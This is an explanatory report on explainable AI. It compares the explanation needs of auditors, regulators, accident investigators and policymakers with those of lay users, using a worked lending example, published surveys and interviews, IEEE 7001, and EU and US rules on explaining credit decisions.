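# What auditors, regulators and policymakers need from explanations of AI systems, compared with lay users

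## Who asks for an explanation, and the main kinds of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on methods for giving people the reasons behind what an AI system does. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, traces the problem of explaining AI to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that applied hand-written rules in fields such as medicine and geology. Developers could print the chain of rules behind an answer, but they often struggled to follow it, and users mostly could not follow it at all.

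Machine learning replaced the hand-written rules with numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting numbers mean little to a reader. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs. Even that network had 941 weights, and large language models have billions.

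ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Because the definition depends on the audience, an explanation that helps one audience may be useless to another.

### The people who ask

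A lay user is a person without technical training who uses an AI system or lives with its decisions. An affected person is a lay user about whom someone has made a decision with the system's help, such as a loan applicant whom a lender has turned down. The applicant can accept the refusal, contest it, or change something before applying again. Wachter and colleagues have similar aims for an explanation. They want it to help the person understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what would bring a different result next time.

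An auditor examines an AI system, decides whether it meets a stated standard, and reports the finding to others. A regulator (in finance, also called a supervisor) is a public authority that can demand information and enforce rules. It must decide whether a lender may keep using a model, has to change it, or deserves a penalty. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes regulators as watchdogs over both the system and everyone around it, with a particular interest in who is to blame for a mistake. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, points out that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable could conclude "yes, to a certain extent" instead of a plain yes or no.

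An accident investigator must establish what caused a harm and what would prevent a repeat. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The passenger may be content to learn that the car was saving a life. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor inputs, and a court wants the rules behind the manoeuvre so that it can assign responsibility. An investigator would need both the developer's and the court's explanations, but the passenger's would be of little use.

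Unlike the other groups, policymakers usually have no particular case or system to judge. They decide what to require of all lenders, or all carmakers. According to ISO/IEC, it helps them to understand what the various explanation methods can and cannot do, since a law that demands an explanation no method can supply will not achieve much.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a system into six roles and groups auditors, regulators and investigators as "examiners". It makes sense to separate examiners from loan applicants, whose interests can clash with the lender's because a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. But examiners work at different stages, as Tomsett and colleagues point out. People who test a system for safety before its release study outputs it might produce, while auditors and forensic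 investigators study outputs it has already produced.

### A lender's model

A small invented example makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. A lender computes a score for each applicant, with income and debt both in thousands of euros:

score = income − 2 × debt − 10 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode

The lender keeps the list of postcodes and approves every applicant who scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 8 and a listed postcode. The applicant scores 40 − 16 − 10 = 14, so the lender refuses the loan.

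The example uses this model because anyone can understand it without special methods and can check an explanation of the refusal against the formula. Outsiders often cannot check an explanation of a real credit model this way.

### Local, global and post-hoc explanations

A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. The sum 40 − 16 − 10 = 14, together with the threshold of 20, is a local explanation of the refusal. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Here, the formula itself is a global explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation.

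Post-hoc explanations are used for models that nobody can read directly. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification defines them as explanations that come from analysing a model after its training. Many post-hoc methods need only black-box access, which means being able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that global explanation matters more to developers, validators and regulators, and local explanation more to individual customers who ask about a credit decision. This fits the decisions each group faces, since an applicant has one refusal to deal with, while a regulator has to answer for every decision the lender makes with the model. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) adds that auditors may need system-level evidence gathered over time, because a model that complied last year may not comply now. Research has nonetheless focused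 heavily on local methods, with SHAP as the standard example in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026).

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the method for automated decisions, illustrate it with a loan applicant on £30,000 a year who would have got the loan on £45,000. All the other inputs stay as they were. For the refused applicant above, at least three counterfactuals are true:

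- With an income of 46 instead of 40, the score would have been 46 − 16 − 10 = 20, and the lender would have approved the loan.
- With a debt of 5 instead of 8, the score would have been 40 − 10 − 10 = 20, again enough.
- With an unlisted postcode, the score would have been 40 − 16 = 24.

Combinations work too, such as an income of 43 with a debt of 6.5.

A computer can find counterfactuals without anybody reading the model. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the real applicant, *x′* for an altered version of the applicant and *y′* for the score that the applicant wants. Wachter and colleagues search for the *x′* that makes this quantity small:

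λ (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises an altered applicant whose score misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. The search repeats with increasing values of λ until the score is close enough to the target. The result is roughly the smallest change that would have reached the target, which Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world".

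Which change is "smallest" depends on how one measures distance. In euros, the debt counterfactual is closest, since it requires a change of 3 thousand and the income counterfactual requires 6 thousand. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of an applicant from the median applicant. Suppose that deviation is 12 thousand for income and 2 thousand for debt. The income change counts as 6/12 = 0.5 and the debt change as 3/2 = 1.5, so income is now the closest. This method doesn't work for the postcode if, for example, 70% of applicants have an unlisted one, because the median deviation is then zero and can't be used as a divisor. Somebody has to set that distance by hand.

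So the choice of distance measure can determine whether the applicant is told about debt, income or the postcode. For reasons like this, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, and considering which inputs a person can change. The debt figure will probably be most useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, while one who wants to contest the refusal needs the postcode.

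### Feature attribution: SHAP and LIME

A feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Players join the game one at a time, and each player's share is the average change in the result when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

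In SHAP the inputs are the players. Before any of them has joined, the best guess at the applicant's score is the average score of all applicants. If the average applicant has an income of 42 and a debt of 6, and 30% of applicants live in listed postcodes, the average score is 42 − 12 − 3 = 27. When the refused applicant's details are added one by one, the income of 40 lowers the expected score from 27 to 25, the debt of 8 lowers it to 21, and the listed postcode lowers it to 14.

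For a formula as simple as this one, and on the assumption that the inputs are independent of each other, every order gives the same changes. Lundberg and Lee's rule for such linear models is to multiply each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value:

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 | 1 | −2 |
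| Debt | 8 | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| Listed postcode (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 0.3 | −10 | −7 |
| Sum | | | | −13 |

The shares add up to 14 − 27 = −13, the gap between this applicant and the average one. Lundberg and Lee call this requirement local accuracy. They also require that an absent input get no share, and that an input's share not shrink when its effect on the output grows. They prove that, among methods that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

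A Shapley share is always relative to a comparison group, and against the average applicant from a listed postcode, the postcode's share would be zero. The independence assumption also matters a good deal in practice. Suppose people in listed postcodes have an average income of 35 and the same debts as everyone else. Learning the postcode first now also changes the best guess about income, so the expected score falls from 27 to 35 − 12 − 10 = 13, a drop of 14 instead of 7. The order in which the facts are learned now affects the result, and the averaged shares may differ even though the formula and the applicant are the same.

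*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the other well-known method. LIME generates many slightly altered copies of one case and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. For the lender's formula, LIME should give about the same weights for everybody, because the formula has the same slope everywhere.

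In real models, the effect of one input can depend on another. If the lender waived the postcode penalty for incomes above 100, LIME would show the full penalty for the applicant with an income of 40 and none for an applicant with an income of 150. Each explanation would be accurate for similar applicants, but neither would reveal the waiver. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, an explanation that is faithful locally need not be faithful globally.

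Attribution and counterfactuals also explain different things about the same refusal. The shares of −2, −4 and −7 account for the score, but an applicant cannot work out from them how far away approval was, because they would be the same if the lender approved everyone with a score of 14 or more.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, regardless of how good the model is. Gilpin and colleagues mention cancer images where a map of the "important" regions may highlight the name of the hospital. Such a map can be faithful to a model that has learned the wrong thing, and it would be useful to an auditor.

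Gilpin and colleagues treat faithfulness and completeness as the same property. When checking a lender, it is better to separate them and use completeness to mean how much of what drives the model's outputs an explanation covers. For example, the statement that an income of 46 would have led to approval is entirely true of the model, but it leaves out the postcode.

The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is sufficient to support the decision but need not identify what affected it. A letter that attributes the refusal to high debt could pass as a justification, even though the same applicant with the same debt would have scored 24 without the postcode penalty. Readers cannot easily tell a rationale from a justification, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list plausible but misleading explanations among the known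 limits of post-hoc methods.

### What the applicant learns, and what the regulator does not

The three counterfactuals and the attribution serve the applicant well. They show that paying off 3 thousand euros of debt would bring approval, as long as the lender does not change the model in the meantime. They also show that the postcode alone made the difference between approval and refusal, which gives the applicant a reason to complain.

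A regulator with the same documents knows that one person was refused a loan because of their postcode, but not how the lender chose the postcodes on its list, whether people there default more often than others with similar income and debt, or how many other applicants fell below 20 only because of the penalty and who they are. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) warns that postcodes can act as proxies for ethnicity, meaning inputs that stand in for a characteristic the model is not allowed to use. The regulator cannot confirm or rule that out from one applicant's file. Wachter and colleagues, whose own method explains single decisions, expect large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

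A single explanation can still point an examiner to a fault that a high accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages it had not seen. They used LIME to explain one prediction and found that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

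Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected that decision, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect. The same is true of the postcode. If the lender's letter to the applicant contains only the income counterfactual, the letter is true, but a regulator who reads it will not learn that the list exists.

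## How the needs of experts and lay users differ

A regulator probably knows more about credit models than an applicant who was refused credit, and also wants to use the explanation for a different purpose. If knowledge matters more, a lender could write one simple explanation for all lay users and one technical explanation for all experts. If purpose matters more, an applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need much of the same information as an auditor.

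### What researchers and crowd workers want from an explanation

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked specialists and lay people the same questions for several tasks. They took 12 criteria for a good explanation from the research literature. Five are faithfulness, completeness, comprehensibility, compactness (giving only the necessary information) and translucence (how openly an explanation states its limits, such as the conditions under which it holds). The other seven are stability (similar cases get similar explanations), communication of the model's uncertainty, interactivity, actionability, coherence with what the reader already knows, novelty and personalisation.

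The specialists were 35 people who work on explainable AI, 32 researchers and three data scientists. Each imagined one of five applications: investment advice, loan assessment, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. They then rated every criterion on a five-point scale for up to six tasks, including auditing the model, improving it, making a decision with its help, and judging what it can and cannot do.

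The lay group was 32 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Liao and colleagues looked for workers who owned financial assets, taught them the criteria with examples from a film recommender, and asked them only about investment advice. They left out the task of improving the model because most crowd workers have never done it. None of the workers claimed to be very knowledgeable about explainable AI.

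These are the average ratings for two of the tasks:

| Criterion | Auditing: researchers | Auditing: crowd workers | Judging capabilities: researchers | Judging capabilities: crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.54 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 4.12 |
| Translucence | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| Completeness | 4.37 | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.49 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| Compactness | 3.03 | 2.62 | 4.00 | 3.12 |

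For auditing, both groups ranked faithfulness, translucence and completeness highest, in that order. One participant said that a compliance check needs explanations that are true to the model and cover all its components, because otherwise the auditor might rely on wrong information. For judging what a system can do, comprehensibility ranked higher and completeness lower than for auditing. Another participant thought that leaving out some details could even help people who are new to a system.

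Ratings of completeness differed more between tasks than between researchers and crowd workers. Researchers rated it 1.14 points higher for auditing than for judging capabilities, and crowd workers rated it 0.50 points higher. For auditing, the two groups' ratings differed by only 0.18 points.

Across all the criteria and all five shared tasks, Liao and colleagues also tested whether the task reordered the criteria differently for researchers than for crowd workers. They found no significant difference. If both groups responded to the tasks in the same way, chance would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.529). So the task may matter more than the person, and a lay person who takes on something like an audit may want roughly what a specialist would.

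The groups did differ in how they rated some criteria overall (p = 0.002). Crowd workers, the lay group, cared more about personalisation, rating it 4.09 for adjusting a system to one's own needs, for example, compared with the researchers' 2.94. The researchers cared more about interactivity when making decisions with the system's help (4.29 against 3.81). Surprisingly, the crowd workers were less interested in short explanations. They rated compactness 2.98 on average over the tasks, compared with 3.45 from the researchers, who may have been guessing at what other people can cope with.

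These numbers call for caution because Liao and colleagues collected opinions about imagined tasks and did not recruit either group as auditors. A sample of 67 people is also small for a comparison across 12 criteria and five tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. The crowd workers were probably more comfortable with technology than the average loan applicant. A high rating for completeness also does not establish that complete explanations help auditors find more faults. Establishing that would require testing auditors' performance.

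### Separating knowledge from objectives

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues for describing what people know separately from what they want to achieve. It distinguishes formal knowledge from education, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (such as medicine or credit), or the wider social setting. The paper divides what people want to achieve into long-term goals, immediate objectives and the specific tasks that serve them. The immediate objectives include debugging a model, checking that it complies with regulations, and contesting a decision.

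One criticism of role-based schemes, including the six roles of Tomsett and colleagues, is that they bundle knowledge and needs together. Such a scheme might reserve detailed information about individual inputs for the people who build models, because they know machine learning best and have to debug. An auditor with much less technical knowledge could want the same detail. A single role for "consumers" of a model has a similar problem, because it would include both doctors and patients. Activists might want to run their own test cases on a model, although few schemes would count them as experts.

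People with different kinds of knowledge may interpret the lender's list of postcodes differently. Suresh and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, as an example of knowledge about the social setting. An applicant who has lived in a listed postcode for 20 years may immediately recognise the list as redlining, while an auditor who is excellent at statistics but doesn't know the city might take it for an ordinary risk factor.

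An applicant who wants to contest the refusal has an aim close to an auditor's, and needs an explanation that is faithful and complete enough to include the postcode. It must also make sense to someone who has never heard of feature attribution. Such an explanation is harder to write than a simple letter or a technical report because, as Liao and colleagues point out, completeness and compactness conflict.

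Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish more sharply between lay and expert uses in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, a conceptual paper without user data. When a service robot surprises its user, they think an explanation the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one, as long as it plausibly fits what the robot does. For compliance checks and forensic work, they insist that explanations reflect the real decision process. They add that these uses may need the least polished presentation, because the people involved are willing to work at understanding the system.

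The advice about lay users seems wrong for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because they would end up arguing against reasons that the model never used. It also fits badly with the survey, in which crowd workers rated faithfulness highest of all the criteria, with an average of 4.38. The lower rating of comprehensibility for auditing gives some support to the point about presentation. But that rating is still fairly high, at 3.49 out of 5, and an expert who is willing to work at an explanation may still not understand it.

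### Lists of roles, and interviews about them

Researchers have produced many lists of roles. *Towards Personalized Explanations for AI Systems* (Rebstadt, Remark and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 63 publications and grouped the people mentioned in them into 12 roles. End users came up 53 times, developers 43 times and regulators 25 times. The people a system makes decisions about came up as a separate role only nine times, less often than investors. A refused loan applicant never operates the system, but a reader of this literature could easily conclude that every lay user does.

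Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, object that much of the matching of roles to needs is speculation. Langer and colleagues, for instance, list 28 requirements and assign them to users, developers, regulators and affected parties, mostly on the strength of what other papers propose. Hoffman and colleagues instead interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI and autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average, and drew up a list of wishes for each role:

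- Legal professionals wanted an analysis of the system's biases, assumptions and limits, and a description of the features it relies on. They also had to be able to explain the system to their clients.
- People who evaluate systems wanted to know how inputs relate to outputs and exactly how the performance measures are defined. They wanted access to the developers whenever the system did something bizarre.
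- For policymakers, the list contains a global explanation, the system's weaknesses, and demonstrations that include unusual cases.
- End users wanted both global and local explanations, somewhere between the superficial and the technical, and a chance to try the system out.

The lists overlap a good deal. Those for lawyers, buyers, project managers and policymakers all include the system's assumptions and limits. Hoffman and colleagues were surprised that people in different roles sometimes needed the same explanation. Nearly all the interviewees had worked in more than one role. Only about half said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had, and several did not care how the system worked.

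One interviewee, who had to present results to a commander, described changing one input at a time to see how the output changed, and checking the tool's answer against a separate analysis. An auditor with black-box access would do much the same. The interviewee's need for these checks also came from the job, because it would be awkward to tell a commander "I do not really know how this answer came out."

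However, all 18 interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and many had worked with military systems. Four had experience as end users, but that was nobody's main role at the time. The end-user list therefore describes well-educated professionals, and applying it to loan applicants would require further evidence.

### IEEE 7001: separate levels for separate groups

IEEE 7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which covers robots and vehicles as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. Its drafters wanted requirements that an assessor can test, and they concluded that one scale could not serve everybody. They wrote a separate scale for each of five groups:

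- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- incident and accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

In this classification, the first two groups are non-experts and the other three are experts. Policymakers have no group of their own, and it is debatable whether they would count as experts.

Each scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. For each level, the assessor only has to determine whether the system has the required property. The draft definitions for robots, in abridged form, are:

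| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
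| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The same log with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help to visualise the log |

At level 1, the user learns about the robot's behaviour in general, and the investigator gets a record of a single event. At level 2, the simulation lets users watch the behaviour instead of reading about it, and the investigator's log includes what the sensors registered and how the actuators (the motors and other moving parts) responded. From this log, an investigator could tell whether a sensor detected a person in the robot's path, but not how the software interpreted the reading.

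At level 3 the user can ask why the robot took its last action and get a spoken or written answer. The investigator, at the same level, gets the robot's decisions but not the reasons for them. The investigator gets those reasons at level 4, where the user can already ask about hypothetical situations. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot might ask what it would do if the user fell down. At level 5 the investigator gets tools for navigating the log, but the drafters left this level undefined for users.

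Users get reasons at a lower level than investigators do. But an investigator's levels are cumulative, so anyone who has the reasons at level 4 also has the sensor readings, commands and decisions to compare them with. A user's levels are not cumulative, so a robot with a "why" function need not come with a manual or a log. Winfield and colleagues report that some drafters doubted that a log should come with an explanation at all, because the system would then be interpreting its own behaviour and could introduce errors.

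On the remaining scales, experts also tend towards material they can check. Certification agencies start with documents on how the maker tested the system, and higher levels of certification may require the source code, the origin of the training data and everything needed to repeat the tests. Lawyers use the other groups' material, along with evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risks.

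A system can score high for one group and low for another. Winfield and colleagues give the example of an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, which needs levels 1 and 2 for users, level 3 for investigators and level 4 for lawyers. They see no need for the "why" and "what if" functions, because the robot has so few behaviours that lights and sounds can indicate them all. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a maker's statement of compliance would be of little use to an auditor on its own, since it might mean only that the system has a user manual.

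### Financial auditors and legal experts

The survey participants only imagined an audit, but Rebstadt and colleagues interviewed seven experienced financial auditors in Germany. The interviews covered AI tools that could help with auditing, for example by flagging possible fraud. These auditors would use AI rather than examine it, but they already have a professional duty to justify their conclusions to others.

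The interviews produced 18 requirements. All seven practitioners wanted a tool that suits their work, explanations that an expert third party can understand, and compliance with existing documentation rules. None cited a rule written specifically for AI. Three also asked for accurate predictions, and three for a view of how the variables interact. The need for explanations that a third party can understand rarely comes up for lay users. An applicant can stop once they understand why they were refused, but an auditor has to record the reasoning so that a colleague, a supervisor or a court can follow it later.

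Rebstadt and colleagues also suggest different explanation methods for different roles. Regulators and the firm's own policy department have to judge the whole model, so they might prefer a model that people can read directly, or a decision tree that approximates the real one. Financial auditors work under time pressure and may lack technical knowledge, so SHAP values for each suspicious transaction might suit them better. The interviews did not test either suggestion.

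The advice for financial auditors seems to contradict the survey, in which completeness ranked near the top for auditing, but the two concern different uses of an explanation. An accountant with a fraud alert uses the SHAP values to decide where to look next, and gets the evidence from the company's books. If the explanation is wrong, the accountant may waste time or overlook something. Someone auditing the fraud model itself may have to use the explanation as evidence, so an error in the explanation can become an error in the finding.

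For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty experts on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of around half an hour each. In the scenario, a bank refuses a loan because a model rates the customer as a high risk. The experts played the bank's internal legal consultant and assessed explanations for an average customer.

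Each expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the inputs by their average influence, and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome. The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. One said they had "read a paper or two" on the subject and still struggled. Legal expertise evidently did not help much with reading a SHAP chart, as one would expect from the separate kinds of knowledge that Suresh and colleagues describe.

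The experts' opinions of the individual methods were more mixed:

| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Unclear, and no use to a customer who wants to contest the refusal |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Divided on clarity; inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | A small majority thought them suitable for contesting; inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
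| Rules | 4 | Divided on clarity; insufficient on the reasons for the decision |

One expert thought the counterfactuals would make a customer happy because they show how to improve the next application, but found they did not help assess the risk of discrimination. Several experts also wanted plain-language text, and a justification for the decision as well as an account of how the model reached it.

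In the questionnaire, the experts preferred local to global explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect regulators to prefer the opposite, but these experts were reading explanations of a single refusal on a customer's behalf. In the interviews, two recommended using both, and one would put the global explanation first. The experts' answers differed little whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

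With so few participants, one or two more questionnaires could change the split on any single method. The experts also assessed explanations for customers, so their verdicts do not directly apply to explanations for an auditor. The most important finding is that specialists in the relevant law could not use standard explanations to check whether a decision was lawful. If a regulator's legal staff have the same difficulty, they will need either different explanations or help from people who can read the charts.

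### Needs by role

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, also consider when each group needs an explanation. In their scheme, which they call illustrative, a regulator needs a global explanation before a system goes into use, to decide whether to approve it. An accident investigator needs local and global explanations after the event. A person who receives a decision needs a local explanation at the same time, so that they can challenge the decision.

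McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care of how a regulator could use a global explanation. They trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks had similar accuracy, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A feature attribution indicated that ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence in the first network, while gender and age had more in the second. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first is less biased, since ignoring such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. The attribution gives the regulator a reason to ask further questions, but it would be of little use to a patient.

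How much error an explanation may contain also depends on its use. Lay users can be just as sensitive to error as experts, though often to different errors. Suppose the lender wrongly tells the refused applicant that cutting their debt from 8 to 6 would be enough. The applicant pays off 2 thousand euros, scores 40 − 12 − 10 = 18, and is refused again. This mistake hardly matters to an auditor checking whether the lender uses postcodes. Leaving out the postcode would ruin the audit but would not harm an applicant who only wants to reapply.

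In the table below, the scope and timing columns largely follow McDermid and colleagues, and the detail column draws on the surveys, the interviews and IEEE 7001. The statistics and acceptable-error columns, and some of the timing entries, are inferences from what each group has to decide.

| Role | Scope | Detail | Statistics | Time available | Acceptable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Local | The inputs that decided the case and what would change the result, in plain language | Few; results for similar applicants if contesting | Short when the decision arrives, longer for a challenge | Omissions, if they do not affect the next step; no wrong reasons or thresholds |
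| Auditor | Global, with local explanations for selected cases | Everything that drives the outputs, the limits of the explanation, and records that a third party can follow | Error rates and outcomes by group, with their uncertainty | The length of the audit | Small, and stated in the finding |
| Regulator | Global; local for complaints | Enough to judge compliance and defend the judgement | Outcomes across all decisions, repeated over time | Before approval, then at each review | Too small to change the verdict on compliance |
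| Accident investigator | Local first, then global | A dated log of inputs, decisions and, if possible, reasons | How often the same conditions occur elsewhere | After the event, often long | Very little in the sequence of events; rival causes can stay open until the evidence rules them out |
| Policymaker | Global, across many systems | What the systems and the explanation methods can and cannot do, with unusual cases | Rates of benefit and harm across a sector | Often short, before a decision on a rule | Rough figures, if better ones would lead to the same rule |

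## What law and supervisors require to be explained, and to whom

Legal rules distinguish fewer roles than researchers do. A lender in the European Union must give one kind of information to an applicant it has refused and another to its supervisory authorities. These duties come from different texts, and some start to apply years after others.

### What a lender owes the refused applicant

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a wholly automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's own examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes a long disagreement over whether this provision amounts to a right to explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest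 court, settled the question in February 2025, when it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. A federal court ruled against the company in 2019. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which the court thought was too little for her to understand her score. The company then supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

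When the customer sued again, a Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. The score that she had received indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
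- the value that the company had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's score. The customer could have recalculated her score from the formula and her own values, and the list would have helped her check whether the company used that formula. An auditor would probably ask for much the same material.

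The Court of Justice held that the company must explain to individuals, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It did not adopt the expert's list as the standard for these explanations. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, and a system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

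The invented lender's formula is so simple that sending it might be acceptable, since the Court objected to complex formulas. But a letter with only the income counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the lender also used the postcode, and the Court requires that people can understand which of their personal data was used.

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority responded with a letter warning the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The answer has to address the individual case, and the authority can fine companies that do not comply.

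Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the article. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

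Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a human makes based on a system's output. The Court had already narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If a lender refuses an applicant without any human involvement, the applicant would therefore probably rely on the GDPR.

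The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, had to take effect in the member states from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a human to step in, obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and request a review.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells them they can ask for the reasons. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used. The official commentary on the rules advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the person. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason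 without saying how long would have been enough. Such a notice could alert the applicant to the postcode, but it would not tell them what change would bring approval.

### What authorities can demand

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into use. The documentation describes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the training data, and the tests for accuracy and possible discrimination. The system must also be able to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. Neither the documentation nor the logs have to be concise or suitable for a lay user.

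Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. They can access these remotely, for example through a programming interface. They can get the source code only if they give reasons, need it to assess whether the system complies, and have already exhausted tests and checks that use the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

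For banks and other regulated financial institutions, the market surveillance authority is normally their existing financial supervisor, under a provision reproduced in *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, a commentary by Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke (2024). One advantage is that the supervisor already knows the bank. But financial supervisors often focus on banks' solvency, and a model that predicts defaults well can still discriminate.

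An equality body that suspects discrimination has to obtain documents less directly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. To examine the lender's postcode list, an equality body would have to ask the lender's financial supervisor for the file.

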